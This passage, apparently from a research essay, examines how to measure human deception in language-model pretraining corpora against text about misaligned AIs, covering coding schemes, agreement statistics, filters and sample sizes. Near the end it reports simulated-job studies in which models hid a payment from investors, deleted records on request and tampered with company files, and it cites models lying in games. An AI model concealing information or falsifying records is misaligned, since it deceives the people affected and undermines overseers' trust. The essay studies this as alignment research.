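Whether the text shows the actor's reasoning could matter for a similar reason. Kutasov and colleagues found that transcripts of an AI resisting temptation worked much better when the AI explained its ethical reasons. They didn't test whether the same is true of bad behaviour, but if it is, a villain's soliloquy would have more effect than a one-line report of his crime.

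Finally, coders should record whether the actor is hiding their aims from someone with authority over them, such as an employer, a court or a commanding officer. Hiding aims from an authority is probably the closest human parallel to an AI deceiving its developers.

### Eight cases

The table applies these labels to eight short texts. The codings are illustrative, and several are open to dispute.

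| Text | Who acts | Behaviour | Kind of text | Attitude and outcome | Reasoning shown? | Aims hidden from an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago's scenes in *Othello* | A soldier | All four | Narrative | Condemned; punished in the end | Yes | Yes, from his general |
| History of a wartime deception operation | An army | Deception | Narrative, analysis | Approved; succeeds | Yes | No |
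| Negotiation manual on overstating your minimum price | A seller | Deception, perhaps by consent | Advice | Recommended; pays off | Yes | No |
| *The Prince* on when rulers should break promises | Rulers | All four | Advice, analysis | Recommended; pays off | Yes | No |
| Email about moving a meeting, from a company later exposed for fraud | Office staff | None visible | Ordinary business | None | No | Impossible to tell |
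| Fraud-prevention leaflet | Criminals | Deception, manipulation | Analysis, advice against | Condemned; outcome varies | Partly | No |
| Story about a surprise party | Friends | Deception | Narrative | Approved; succeeds | Partly | No |
| Report of a poker bluff | A player | Deception by consent | Narrative | Neutral; succeeds | Yes | No |

Iago is easy to classify as deceptive if the coder has the whole play. But auditors usually work with short passages, and Iago sounds like a loyal friend when he talks to Othello, so a coder who saw only those lines might trust him. The coders could read a summary of the play first, but a summary that gives away the plot would lead them to see deception in every line.

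The story of the wartime operation is plainly about deception, but the soldiers deceive the enemy on their commanders' orders. Whether the audit should count it depends on what the auditor is worried about. A history like this could make a model more willing to lie when instructed to, without making it more willing to lie to its developers.

An audit that counted only people who deceive those in charge of them would omit *The Prince*, a famous handbook on getting and keeping power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation cites Machiavelli as recommending political tactics that we would probably call manipulative, but his advice is for rulers, who have no superior to hide their aims from.

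The email tests whether coders stick to the text. Someone who recognises the company's name may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the meeting was about hiding losses. But if coders use what they know about the company, their labels will depend on how closely they followed the trial. It is safer to label only what the passage shows, even though this will miss some of the fraud.

Hardly anyone worries about surprise parties, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. The friends deliberately give the guest of honour a false belief. Grotius might have excused them because she would have consented if she'd known. He used that kind of argument to excuse comforting a sick friend with a falsehood. A codebook could exempt deception when consent can be presumed, but con men also tell themselves that their victims won't mind.

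Seven of the eight texts count under the broadest reading of the table, but only Iago counts under the strictest, which requires the actor to hide their aims from an authority. If the coders record each detail separately, other researchers can recalculate the total under a different reading without relabelling the texts.

### Would two coders agree?

The usual way to find out is to have two people label the same passages independently. The share of passages on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who label almost everything "no deception" will agree most of the time whatever they are thinking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share we'd expect by chance, then

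κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

It is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Suppose, in an invented example, that Ana and Ben each label 100 passages:

| | Ben: deception | Ben: no deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: deception | 10 | 5 |
| Ana: no deception | 5 | 80 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 passages. Each finds deception in 15% of them, so random labeling at that rate would produce agreement 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Suppose instead that each had found deception in only five passages, but never in the same one. They would still agree on 90 passages, but kappa would be about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. So 90% agreement is very weak evidence of reliable labeling when the category is rare.

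The researchers in the studies below didn't ask coders about deception, but some asked about related features of stories. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) had people rate, from 1 to 5, how central certain elements were to three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Two of these elements are close to what an audit of deception would need: conflict, and a character's thoughts, reasoning and motives. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ratings on a scale, was 0.77 for the first and 0.78 for the second. So coders can agree fairly well on whether a passage shows someone's reasoning.

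The coders agreed less on judgments that required more inference. Kappa was 0.80 for whether a highlighted word referred to an event but 0.61 for whether one event caused or enabled another. To label deception, a coder often has to infer what a character believes and that he wants someone else to believe something different. Agreement on that would probably be lower still, except where the narrator states it explicitly.

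The agreement figures for conflict and reasoning may also be somewhat higher than an audit would get. Johnson and colleagues spent several months refining their instructions with the coders. They also chose 85% of the passages because a classifier had rated them as probably narrative. In the much larger collection they later scored by machine, most documents scored near the minimum for conflict and the other elements involving characters. Coders working on a random sample of the web would rarely see what they were looking for, and a few disagreements would then lower the agreement figure a lot, as they did in Ana and Ben's second attempt.

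To supply missing context, Johnson and colleagues gave their coders a short machine-written summary of the document each passage came from. They told the model to describe only what was explicitly there and not to interpret it. That avoids prejudicing the coder, but such a summary might well describe Iago as an officer who advises Othello about his marriage, without mentioning the deception.

Agreement was lower on a simpler question in *ARGUS* (2026), a study of how stories persuade people in arguments. Seven coders only had to say whether a comment was a story, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders, was 0.40, or "fair" on a common scale. They'd had only a brief training session, so better preparation might have helped. But comparing the coders in pairs revealed two distinct groups, each with its own fairly consistent idea of what a story is. Coders labeling deception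 could easily split in a similar way if half of them thought poker bluffs were just part of the game. Averaging their labels would then produce an estimate that matched neither group's view. Publishing an estimate for each group would be more informative, as would changing the codebook to ask about consent directly.

Some labels may not be worth keeping because raters disagree too much about them. For *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024), two experts rated 12 elements of style in 50 personal stories, and the researchers left out of their analysis any element with agreement (alpha) below 0.2, a lenient threshold. An auditor could likewise drop a label such as betrayal if raters' agreement on it was too low. But the behaviour could still affect a model. The subtlest manipulation is probably the hardest to label, and nobody knows whether models learn less from it.

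If people can agree on the labels, a machine can probably apply them at scale. Johnson and colleagues tested three language models against their human coders and chose Gemma, whose alpha with the human labels was 0.75 for both conflict and reasoning. They used Gemma's labels to train two small classifiers, which they ran on about 13 million passages. The classifiers agreed with people only slightly less, with an alpha of 0.72 for both. An auditor of deception could copy this procedure but would have to repeat the comparison with human coders for every label, because a language model that is good at spotting conflict might still miss a palter.

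### What the filters leave behind

Developers filter their training text before anyone audits it, and they may already have removed some of the text that such a codebook would count. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets to see how developers try to keep out harmful material. They sorted the methods into eight groups:

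- using only authoritative sources
- choosing web pages by some sign of approval, such as upvotes on Reddit
- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
- removing pages that a classifier rates as toxic
- removing text that contains words on a list
- blocking certain websites
- involving people in the selection
- following an internal safety policy

None of these groups is specifically for manipulation or deception. That is only weak evidence that developers don't filter for them. Stranisci and Hardmeier were interested in harm to groups vulnerable to discrimination, so they searched the reports for words like "toxic", "hate" and "stereotype" rather than "fraud". The reports can also be vague. Google's Gemini team, for example, mentions removing harmful content according to its policies, which might or might not cover scams. The reports for ten of the models in the review, including Claude,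 GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any such filtering.

The methods they describe are mostly poorly suited to detecting deception. A list of offensive words will catch a villain who swears but miss charming manipulation, such as the feigned reluctance to speak with which Iago does most of his damage. Blocking websites may remove some scams, but it will usually miss a novel about a swindler because the novel is on a respectable site.

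Quality filters could have a larger effect because they remove much more text. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to sentences and documents from Common Crawl that mention named people, and reported results separately for men and women of Western and post-colonial origin. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of this material for every group. A filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia removed 11% to 17%, and one based on a collection of web pages removed 33% to 45%.

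No one designed those filters with deception in mind, and it's hard to guess whether they would increase or reduce the amount of it. Wikipedia has many articles about frauds and coups, but its style isn't much like that of a thriller or a scam email. A filter that favours text like Wikipedia's might therefore keep analyses of deception and remove stories that follow the deceiver's thoughts. Two corpora could then have the same share of text about deception but differ in how much of it shows a liar's reasoning, and an auditor would notice only if the codebook recorded whether each text shows that reasoning.

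## How common is such text, and what does it do to the estimate?

Apparently nobody has published an estimate of how much of a pretraining corpus shows people deceiving, manipulating or betraying each other, or scheming for power. The worry that such text would swamp a count of AI villains is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one, since novels, newspapers and history books are full of treachery and few of them involve AI. The size of the problem depends on whether such text makes up closer to 1% or 25% of the corpus, and on exactly what the auditor counts.

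### What open corpora contain

Researchers have measured several things that overlap with human deception, such as crime, conflict and fiction. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Language models labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained to imitate them labelled the rest. The researchers also worked out what would remain after applying two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, and DCLM keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

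These are the categories where an auditor might expect to find a lot of deception and power-seeking, as shares of tokens:

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Topic: finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Topic: literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Topic: social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Topic: crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
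| Format: personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Format: news article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Format: creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

None of these categories can serve as a measure of deception, and some of the names are misleading. "Literature" means criticism, linguistics and philosophy. A chapter of a novel is classified by its subject, so a fictional first date falls under social life. Financial crime falls under finance and business, so an article about an embezzler probably isn't in "crime and law". Creative writing is the closest thing to a measure of fiction, but it includes poems and song lyrics.

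The small shares are also less certain than they look. On pages where the large model was confident of the format, the small classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time. If even 1% of blogs and news articles are misclassified as creative writing, they make up a noticeable part of that category's 1.9% share. Still, the DCLM filter leaves about four times as much creative writing as the FineWeb-Edu filter, so corpora probably differ in their share of fiction.

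The Pile, a corpus that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) compiled from 22 sources, very likely has several times as much fiction as ordinary web text does, because it includes books. Three collections of books make up 15% of it. The largest mixes fiction with nonfiction, and Gao and colleagues don't give the proportions. Film and television subtitles add 1.5%. The corpus is also 18% web pages from Common Crawl, 14% medical papers and 6% court opinions.

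Johnson and colleagues measured something closer to the behaviour itself in Dolma. They left out code, mathematics and scientific papers, and planned a sample that was 84% web pages and news, 6% encyclopedic text, 5% old books from Project Gutenberg and 5% Reddit posts. Conflict was more central to the passages from Reddit and Project Gutenberg than to those from Wikipedia. Pages about crime and law scored high on conflict but low on showing events from someone's point of view. A lot of writing about crime may therefore tell a model what the criminal did but little about what he was thinking.

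A passage can contain plenty of conflict and no visible deceit, like one in the study that reports a woman's conviction for punching another in the face. Johnson and colleagues also warn that their sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so its absolute figures don't apply to Dolma as a whole. Passages from the same source differed from each other almost as much as passages from the entire sample, so an auditor can't estimate the amount of deception from Reddit's share of the corpus.

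*Towards Safer Pretraining* estimates that toxic pages involving illegal activities make up 0.82% of Common Crawl. This is the closest figure to a measured share of text about wrongdoing, but it is a poor substitute for a count of deception and power-seeking because a story about deception needn't be toxic.

### The Enron emails

The Pile includes a large public collection of emails from staff at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses from investors. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that all 38 language models they tested lied at least once in a game that rewarded lying. They suggest that models may have learned some of this from the Enron emails, which they estimate make up about 0.16% of the Pile and describe as an example of corporate deception and fraud.

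Gao and colleagues, whom they cite for the Pile, give a slightly different figure of 0.14%. That is the emails' share of the bytes in one full pass of training, during which the model reads each email twice. Counting each email once, the share is 0.11%. In a version of the Pile without the copyrighted parts, described in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024), the share is 0.19%. It is higher only because removing the main collections of modern books made the total smaller.

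Counting documents gives yet another answer. Gao and colleagues list each source's total size and average document size. These figures imply that the Pile has about 146 million documents, of which about 518,000, or 0.35%, are Enron emails. Because emails are short, the Enron emails make up a larger share of the documents than of the text.

| What is counted | Enron's share of the Pile |
|---|---|
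| Bytes, each email once | 0.11% |
| Bytes, as the model reads them in training | 0.14% |
| Bytes in training, without the copyrighted parts | 0.19% |
| Documents | 0.35% |

These are all shares of text *from Enron*. They would be shares of deception only if every email helped to deceive someone, and most messages in a company are routine even if its accounts are fraudulent. Suppose that one Enron email in 200 shows deception (an invented figure). Then about 2,600 emails count, or one in every 56,000 documents in the Pile, and the share of documents falls from 0.35% to less than 0.002%. In this example, labelling individual messages instead of the whole company changes the estimate by a factor of 200, compared with a factor of three for the choice between bytes and documents.

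The emails could still be harmful. Gao and colleagues included them because the Pile had almost no other email, so they could have an outsized influence on what a model learns about how office workers write to each other. But they could have just as much influence if the staff had been honest, and DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't test whether models trained without the emails lie less.

### Swamping, with invented figures

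In a hypothetical corpus, 0.05% of documents show misaligned AIs, 8% show people deceiving each other, and none show both. An auditor who pools the two categories gets 8.05%, but documents showing misaligned AIs make up only about 0.6% of that total (0.05/8.05).

If another corpus had the same amount of human deception but twice as much text about misaligned AIs, its pooled share would be 8.10%. That is barely different from the first corpus's share, even though an auditor interested in misaligned AIs would want to know that the text about them had doubled.

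How many documents would the auditor have to label to notice? The usual formula for comparing two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number needed from each corpus:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*z*₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, counting errors in both directions. *z*₂ is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The first factor is therefore about 7.85.

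For the pooled count, *p*₁ is 0.0805 and *p*₂ is 0.0810:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.07402 + 0.07444) / 0.0005² ≈ 4.7 million.

If the auditor counts text about AI alone, *p*₁ is 0.0005 and *p*₂ is 0.0010:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.00050 + 0.00100) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000.

Both calculations use the same difference between the corpora, 0.05 percentage points, but their numerators differ. The numerator measures how much a share varies from one random sample to the next. With 47,000 documents per corpus, chance differences in the amount of human text would typically be about 0.18 points, over three times as large as the difference the auditor is looking for. The pooled comparison would then detect the doubling about 6% of the time, hardly better than the 5% false-alarm rate.

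An auditor can't assume that a change of 0.05 points is too small to matter. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a large effect on one of Tice and colleagues' models when it saw them late in training, though they made up less than 0.1% of all the text it had seen. The same amount of ordinary text scattered through a corpus would probably have much less effect.

No one could label 4.7 million documents from each corpus by hand, but a classifier could. The classifiers that Johnson and colleagues trained scored about 13 million passages. If sampling error were the only problem, a well-funded auditor could solve it by paying for enough machine labelling.

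The more serious problem is that two real corpora won't have exactly the same amount of human text. Suppose the second corpus has 7.9% instead of 8%. Its pooled share is then 7.9% + 0.1% = 8.0%, which is lower than the first corpus's 8.05%, although it has twice as many AI villains. A larger sample only makes the auditor more confident that the second corpus has less bad text, which is true of the pooled category but false of the text about AI.

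### What a classifier's mistakes do

The calculation so far assumes that every label is correct. Epidemiologists, whose tests also make mistakes, call the catch rate *s* a test's *sensitivity*. They call 1 − *f* its *specificity*, where *f* is the false-flag rate.

Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and run it on 100,000 documents from the first invented corpus:

| | Misaligned AIs | Human deception |
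|---|---|---|
| Documents that truly belong | 50 | 8,000 |
| Of these, caught | 45 | 7,200 |
| Other documents wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | 920 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 96% | 11% |

False flags far outnumber true ones only in the rare category. If the number of documents about misaligned AIs doubled, the flagged share would rise only from 1.04% to 1.09%. A classifier's errors can therefore far outnumber its correct flags of text about AI, even if the auditor never counts any human text.

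The usual remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), which recovers the true share *p* from the flagged share *q*. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. For text about misaligned AIs, the classifier flags 1.0445% of documents, so *p* = (0.010445 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0005, or 0.05%, which matches the true share.

The correction works here only because we know the false-flag rate exactly. Suppose the auditor believes the rate is 1% but it is really 1.05%. The corrected estimate is then 0.106%, over twice the true value. If the rate is really 0.95%, the estimate is slightly below zero. The auditor would have to check about 150,000 documents by hand to measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the corrected estimate could still be anywhere from zero to twice the true value.

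Reading only the flagged documents takes much less work. Out of 100,000 documents, the classifier flags about 1,045. An auditor who reads those will find 45 true cases, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 50. The auditor still needs to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure in the corpus because the five missed documents are among almost 99,000 unflagged ones. The auditor can instead estimate it from a hand-labelled test set with many true cases, as Tice and colleagues did for their blocklist, provided those cases are about as hard to recognise as the ones in the corpus.

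Classifier errors also reduce the advantage of counting text about AI separately. If the auditor uses the classifier's flags without checking them, detecting the doubling takes about 840,000 documents per corpus for text about AI alone, and about 6 million for the pooled count. Counting separately then takes about one-seventh as many documents as pooling, compared with about one-hundredth when every label is correct. If someone reads the AI flags and discards the false ones, counting separately takes about 52,000 documents, and that person has to read fewer than 600 of them.

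For human text, the same mistakes matter much less in relative terms. If the false-flag rate is 1.05% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate goes from 8% to 8.05%, a difference too small to matter in a study of human deception. But 0.05 points is as much as all the text about misaligned AIs in the corpus. In a pooled count, an error too small for the auditor to notice could hide that text completely or make it look twice as common.

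A classifier for human deception would probably also be less accurate than this one, because it would have to judge what people intend. At 95% specificity, it would wrongly flag 4,600 of the 92,000 documents without human deception, and about 39% of its flags would be wrong.

### Documents, passages or tokens

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents: 9,980 web pages of 1,000 tokens each and 20 novels of 100,000 tokens each. Human deception appears in 780 of the web pages and all 20 novels, a total of 800 documents, or 8%. Five web pages show a misaligned AI.

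If all the text is divided into passages of 200 tokens, each web page has five passages, and in the pages that count, one of the five shows the behaviour. Each novel has 500 passages, and 25 of them show deception.

| What is counted | Human deception | Misaligned AIs | AI share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with at least one such passage | 8% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| All the tokens in those documents | 23% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
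| Passages that show the behaviour | 2.1% | 0.008% | 0.4% |

The text is the same in each row, but the human share varies by a factor of eleven. It's highest in the middle row because the novels make up only 0.2% of the documents but a sixth of the tokens, and the auditor counted every page of them, including passages unrelated to deception or power-seeking.

Real corpora can be even more lopsided. In the Pile, the three collections of books make up about 14% of the bytes (counting each book once) but only 0.17% of the documents. If a developer removed them all, an auditor counting documents would hardly notice, but measured in tokens it would be one of the largest possible changes to the corpus.

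The best unit to count depends on what the auditor wants the number for. Developers usually filter whole documents, so the number of documents and the tokens in them show how much a filter would remove. If the auditor wants to know how much training a model gets in predicting deceptive behaviour, passages are more informative, because a model learns from each token and most of the tokens in a novel with one betrayal aren't about the betrayal. But a short passage may not show that anyone is lying. It might be sensible for coders to read the whole document, then mark and count the passages where deception occurs. This is a lot of work for a 100,000-token novel, so an auditor who does it will probably sample very few novels.

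Auditors also have to choose whether to count repeated text once or each time the model trains on it. One pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and the largest book collection one and a half times on average. Counting each distinct text once would therefore understate Wikipedia's share of training and overstate the share of the web pages, which are included only once.

### A looser definition

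Estimates of how much hate speech Common Crawl contains vary widely with the definition used. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano estimated that 4.02% to 5.24% of Common Crawl is hate speech. When they counted every page with at least one hateful word or phrase from a list, the figure was 17.78%. *Towards Safer Pretraining* gives 4.1% for toxic content of every kind. Without sexual content, that falls to less than 2%, which includes hate speech. The samples come from different years, but the definitions probably explain most of the disagreement.

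Human deception is a vaguer idea than hate speech, so its share could vary even more. The next table keeps text about misaligned AIs at 0.05% and shows what is needed to detect a doubling, assuming correct labels. The human shares are invented.

| What counts as human template text | Human share | Pooled share before and after | Documents needed per corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI text alone) | 0% | 0.05% → 0.10% | 47,000 |
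| Only people who hide their aims from an authority | 1% | 1.05% → 1.10% | 670,000 |
| Any deception of one person by another | 8% | 8.05% → 8.10% | 4.7 million |
| Any deception, plus advertising and hard bargaining | 25% | 25.05% → 25.10% | 11.8 million |

Narrowing the human definition reduces the resources the pooled comparison needs, but even the strictest of the three definitions requires about 14 times the resources of counting AI text alone.

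Critics of counting human text tend to forget that the definition of AI text matters just as much. If an auditor combined the 9.30% of documents that Tice and colleagues' broad blocklist flagged with a 1% estimate based on a strict definition of human deception, text about AI would make up about 90% of the total. This would be a bad comparison, because most of the flagged documents don't show an AI misbehaving, but it is no worse than comparing every white lie in a corpus with only the text in which AIs betray their makers. Both definitions should be about equally strict before anyone claims that human text is a hundred times more common.

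### What swamping is an objection to

These are good reasons not to add the two counts together, but an auditor can still measure human text by giving each category its own label and estimate. With the 47,000 documents needed to detect a doubling of AI text, the auditor could also estimate the human share to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Labelling the same documents for human deception wouldn't make the AI estimate less precise, but it would take more work, since someone would have to answer a second question about each document.

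Common text is also easier to measure than rare text, so a count of human villains could be reliable even if it isn't much use for estimating how common AI villains are. If the true share of documents with human villains is 8%, a random sample of 2,800 is enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. Detecting an increase from 8% to 8.8% takes about 19,000 documents per corpus, well under half the number needed to detect a doubling of text about AI villains.

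Even if everybody already knows that text about deception is common, a precise estimate would be useful, because "common" could mean 2% or 30%. A developer might be willing to remove 2% of a corpus in an experiment, but could hardly consider removing 30%. If models do learn conduct from human characters, the share would also help in estimating how much of this learning later training would have to correct. If a corpus had 160 documents about human deception for each one about a misaligned AI, that would be a reason to doubt that AI stories are a model's main source of ideas about lying, though it wouldn't show which source affects the model's behaviour more.

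A nearly identical share in every corpus would be worth knowing about before anyone spent money on an experiment. If the share were low, or varied between the two filters as much as creative writing does, the swamping objection would be much weaker.

The objection therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. Two people with a codebook could label 2,800 documents in a few weeks, enough to tell whether the human share is closer to 1%, 8% or 25%.

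## Can the effect of text that is everywhere be tested?

If auditors found that 8% of the documents show human deception, they still wouldn't know how those documents affect a model. The obvious test is to compare models trained on different amounts of such text, but every capable model has learned from a great deal of it.

### No unexposed models

Researchers test a drug by comparing people who took it with people who didn't. Testing the effect of text about liars in the same way would require a useful language model trained without it, and none exists. To train one, a developer would have to leave out most fiction, history, news and gossip. The model would then differ from an ordinary one in so many ways that nobody could trace its behaviour to the lack of text about liars.

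Researchers could instead compare models trained on more human deception with models trained on less. But corpora made from ordinary web pages probably contain fairly similar shares of it. Where the shares differ, they probably rise and fall with the overall share of fiction and history. A corpus with twice as many novels contains more betrayals, but also more dialogue, more death scenes, and more characters who tell the truth even when it does them great harm. If a model trained on this corpus lies more often, any of these differences could be the reason.

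Text about AI is easier to study because it is rare. Tice and colleagues could remove most of it and still keep about nine-tenths of their corpus.

### Why it could take 84 times as many models

Suppose researchers have collected models trained on different corpora. In this invented example, the share of text about human deception runs from 7% to 9%, and the share about misaligned AIs runs from 0.01% to 0.1%. Suppose also that effects follow the logarithm of the share, so each doubling of a category changes the misalignment rate by the same amount:

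misalignment rate = *a* + *b* ln(human share) + *c* ln(AI share) + noise.

The researchers want to estimate *b*, the effect of human text, and *c*, the effect of text about AI. If the two shares vary independently, the standard error of each estimate (roughly, how far off it is likely to be) is about

*σ* / (*s*√*n*).

Here *n* is the number of models, *σ* is the typical size of the noise, and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the share across the corpora.

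1. From the lowest share to the highest, the logarithm of the human share rises by ln(9/7) ≈ 0.251. The logarithm of the AI share rises by ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 2.303.
2. If half the corpora are at each end of the range, *s* is half of these figures, or about 0.126 for human text and 1.151 for text about AI.
3. The AI share therefore has 2.303/0.251 ≈ 9.16 times the spread.
4. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so making up for a spread 9.16 times smaller takes 9.16² ≈ 84 times as many models.

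With 20 models and noise of 3 percentage points, the researchers could estimate the effect of doubling the AI text to within about 0.8 points either way. Their estimate for doubling the human text could be off by more than 7 points, which is too imprecise to be much use. To match the precision of the AI estimate, they would need about 1,680 models. Tice and colleagues spent $35,000 on each of their models, so at that rate 1,680 models would cost about $59 million.

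The test would require even more models with real corpora. If the human share has a correlation of 0.9 with the share of fiction and history, adjusting for fiction and history multiplies the number of models needed by another 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3. Researchers would then need about 440 times as many models as they would for text about AI.

The logarithm is probably more accurate than assuming that each extra percentage point has the same effect, since a model's millionth story about a swindler is likely to affect it less than its first. The choice matters a lot here because, if each point did have the same effect, human text would be easier to study than AI text. The human share varies by 2 points and the AI share by only 0.09.

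The factor of 84 also applies only to existing corpora. If researchers built corpora with a human share ranging from 2% to 20%, that share would vary tenfold, just like the AI share, and the disadvantage would disappear. So the lack of contrast in existing corpora is a reason to run experiments, which could still answer the question.

### Does the behaviour look human?

People often try an easier way to answer the question, which is to ask what a model's behaviour resembles. Claude Opus 4.6 resembled a crooked executive when it fixed prices in a simulated business, and Claude Opus 4 resembled an AI from a story when it continued a sentence about its "secret goal" by mentioning paperclips. Marks and colleagues treat resemblance to characters in the training text as evidence for their account of where the Assistant comes from, but they admit that it is often hard to say whether a given behaviour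 supports that account.

Teachers face a similar problem when two pupils hand in the same homework. If the answers are right, both pupils may have done the work, but if both wrote that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1606, one of them probably copied. Price-fixing is like a right answer, because it raises profits and a model could learn it from training rewards. Paperclips are more like the wrong date, since no training reward would lead a model to them.

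Even the paperclip answer is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers wrote the first half of the sentence, in which the Assistant has a secret goal and wants to hide it, and the model only had to supply the goal. The answer shows where the model got the idea of paperclips, but not that stories about AI made it inclined to keep secrets.

For human text, the best evidence of this kind would be a human habit that doesn't help the model. Marks and colleagues give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon and seems to reason worse when it does. A model trained only to win would have no reason to panic, so the panic probably comes from human text. An auditor could look for similar habits in deception, such as excusing a late report by claiming to have been ill. But this would still show only that the model lies in a human style.

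The failures of AI agents that researchers reported in summer 2026 are even harder to trace. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated jobs and searched for serious misbehaviour. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. It tells 11 investors that they will share $180,000, although the company's lawyer hasn't approved the figure. The accounts show a $35,000 payment to Marcus. When an investor asks why the total seems low, GPT-5.5 drafts a friendly reply that leaves out the payment. Marcus then calls the line about the payment outdated and asks GPT-5.5 to delete it, which it does.

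This resembles the behavior of an obedient robot or a bookkeeper who doesn't ask awkward questions, and the corpus has plenty of such bookkeepers. But developers train models to do what users ask, which might be enough to explain it. GPT-5.5 did refuse Marcus's later request to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it secretly warned the investors, as a whistleblower might. An auditor who relied on these resemblances would have to conclude that the same model, in the same situation, had imitated two opposite kinds of people.

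Lynch and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model tampered with company records. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on only some of the models. Still, all of these models have presumably learned from a large amount of text about fraud, so the gap between 0 and 20 suggests that human text alone does not determine how a model behaves.

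### When bad data made correction easier

Text about human deception might make finished assistants better rather than worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something like this for toxic language. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on cleaned web pages from the C4 dataset plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied the 4chan share from none to 25%, training two models at each level.

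As one would expect, the base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose from zero to 20%. But the researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, and most of them worked better on the models that had learned from some toxic text. These are toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts:

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
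| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10%. Above that, it rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text.

Li and colleagues think the reason is how the model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its activations, so the directions overlap. They measure a concept's *entanglement* by its largest overlap with any other:

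entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each **v** is a direction of length 1. If a model has rarely met toxic text, its direction for toxicity might overlap heavily with the one for, say, slang. Pushing the model away from toxicity then also damages its grasp of slang. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a neglected concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, they found that toxic training text made toxicity easier to detect from the activations, which fits the same explanation.

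Text about human deception could work in a similar way. A model trained on many examples of lying might have a clearer concept of it, and post-training could then suppress lying without making the model worse at negotiation or fiction. OpenAI mentions the result as a possible parallel to its own experiment, in which documents about misbehaving AIs sometimes led to better behaviour than documents about good ones. OpenAI tentatively suggests that a model trained on examples of failures may learn good behaviour faster in later training.

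The toxicity result may not apply directly to deception. C4 contains very little toxic text, so the first few per cent of 4chan taught the models something new. Every corpus already contains plenty of human deception, so a model may already have all the examples it needs for a clear concept of lying. Lies are also often impossible to recognise from the words alone, as toxic language can be. A clear concept of lying only helps if post-training makes use of it, and in situations that post-training doesn't cover, the model might still behave like the worse base model.

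But given this result, an auditor who finds more human deception in one corpus than another can't assume that the finished assistant will be worse, and a developer who removes such text might make the model's lying harder to correct. Experimenters should therefore measure models both before and after post-training and look for changes in either direction.

### Varying human deception directly

Each experiment proposed here could produce a result that one side of the dispute would find hard to explain. In the most direct one, researchers would pretrain small models on corpora that contain the same text about AI but different amounts of human deception, such as 2% and 20%.

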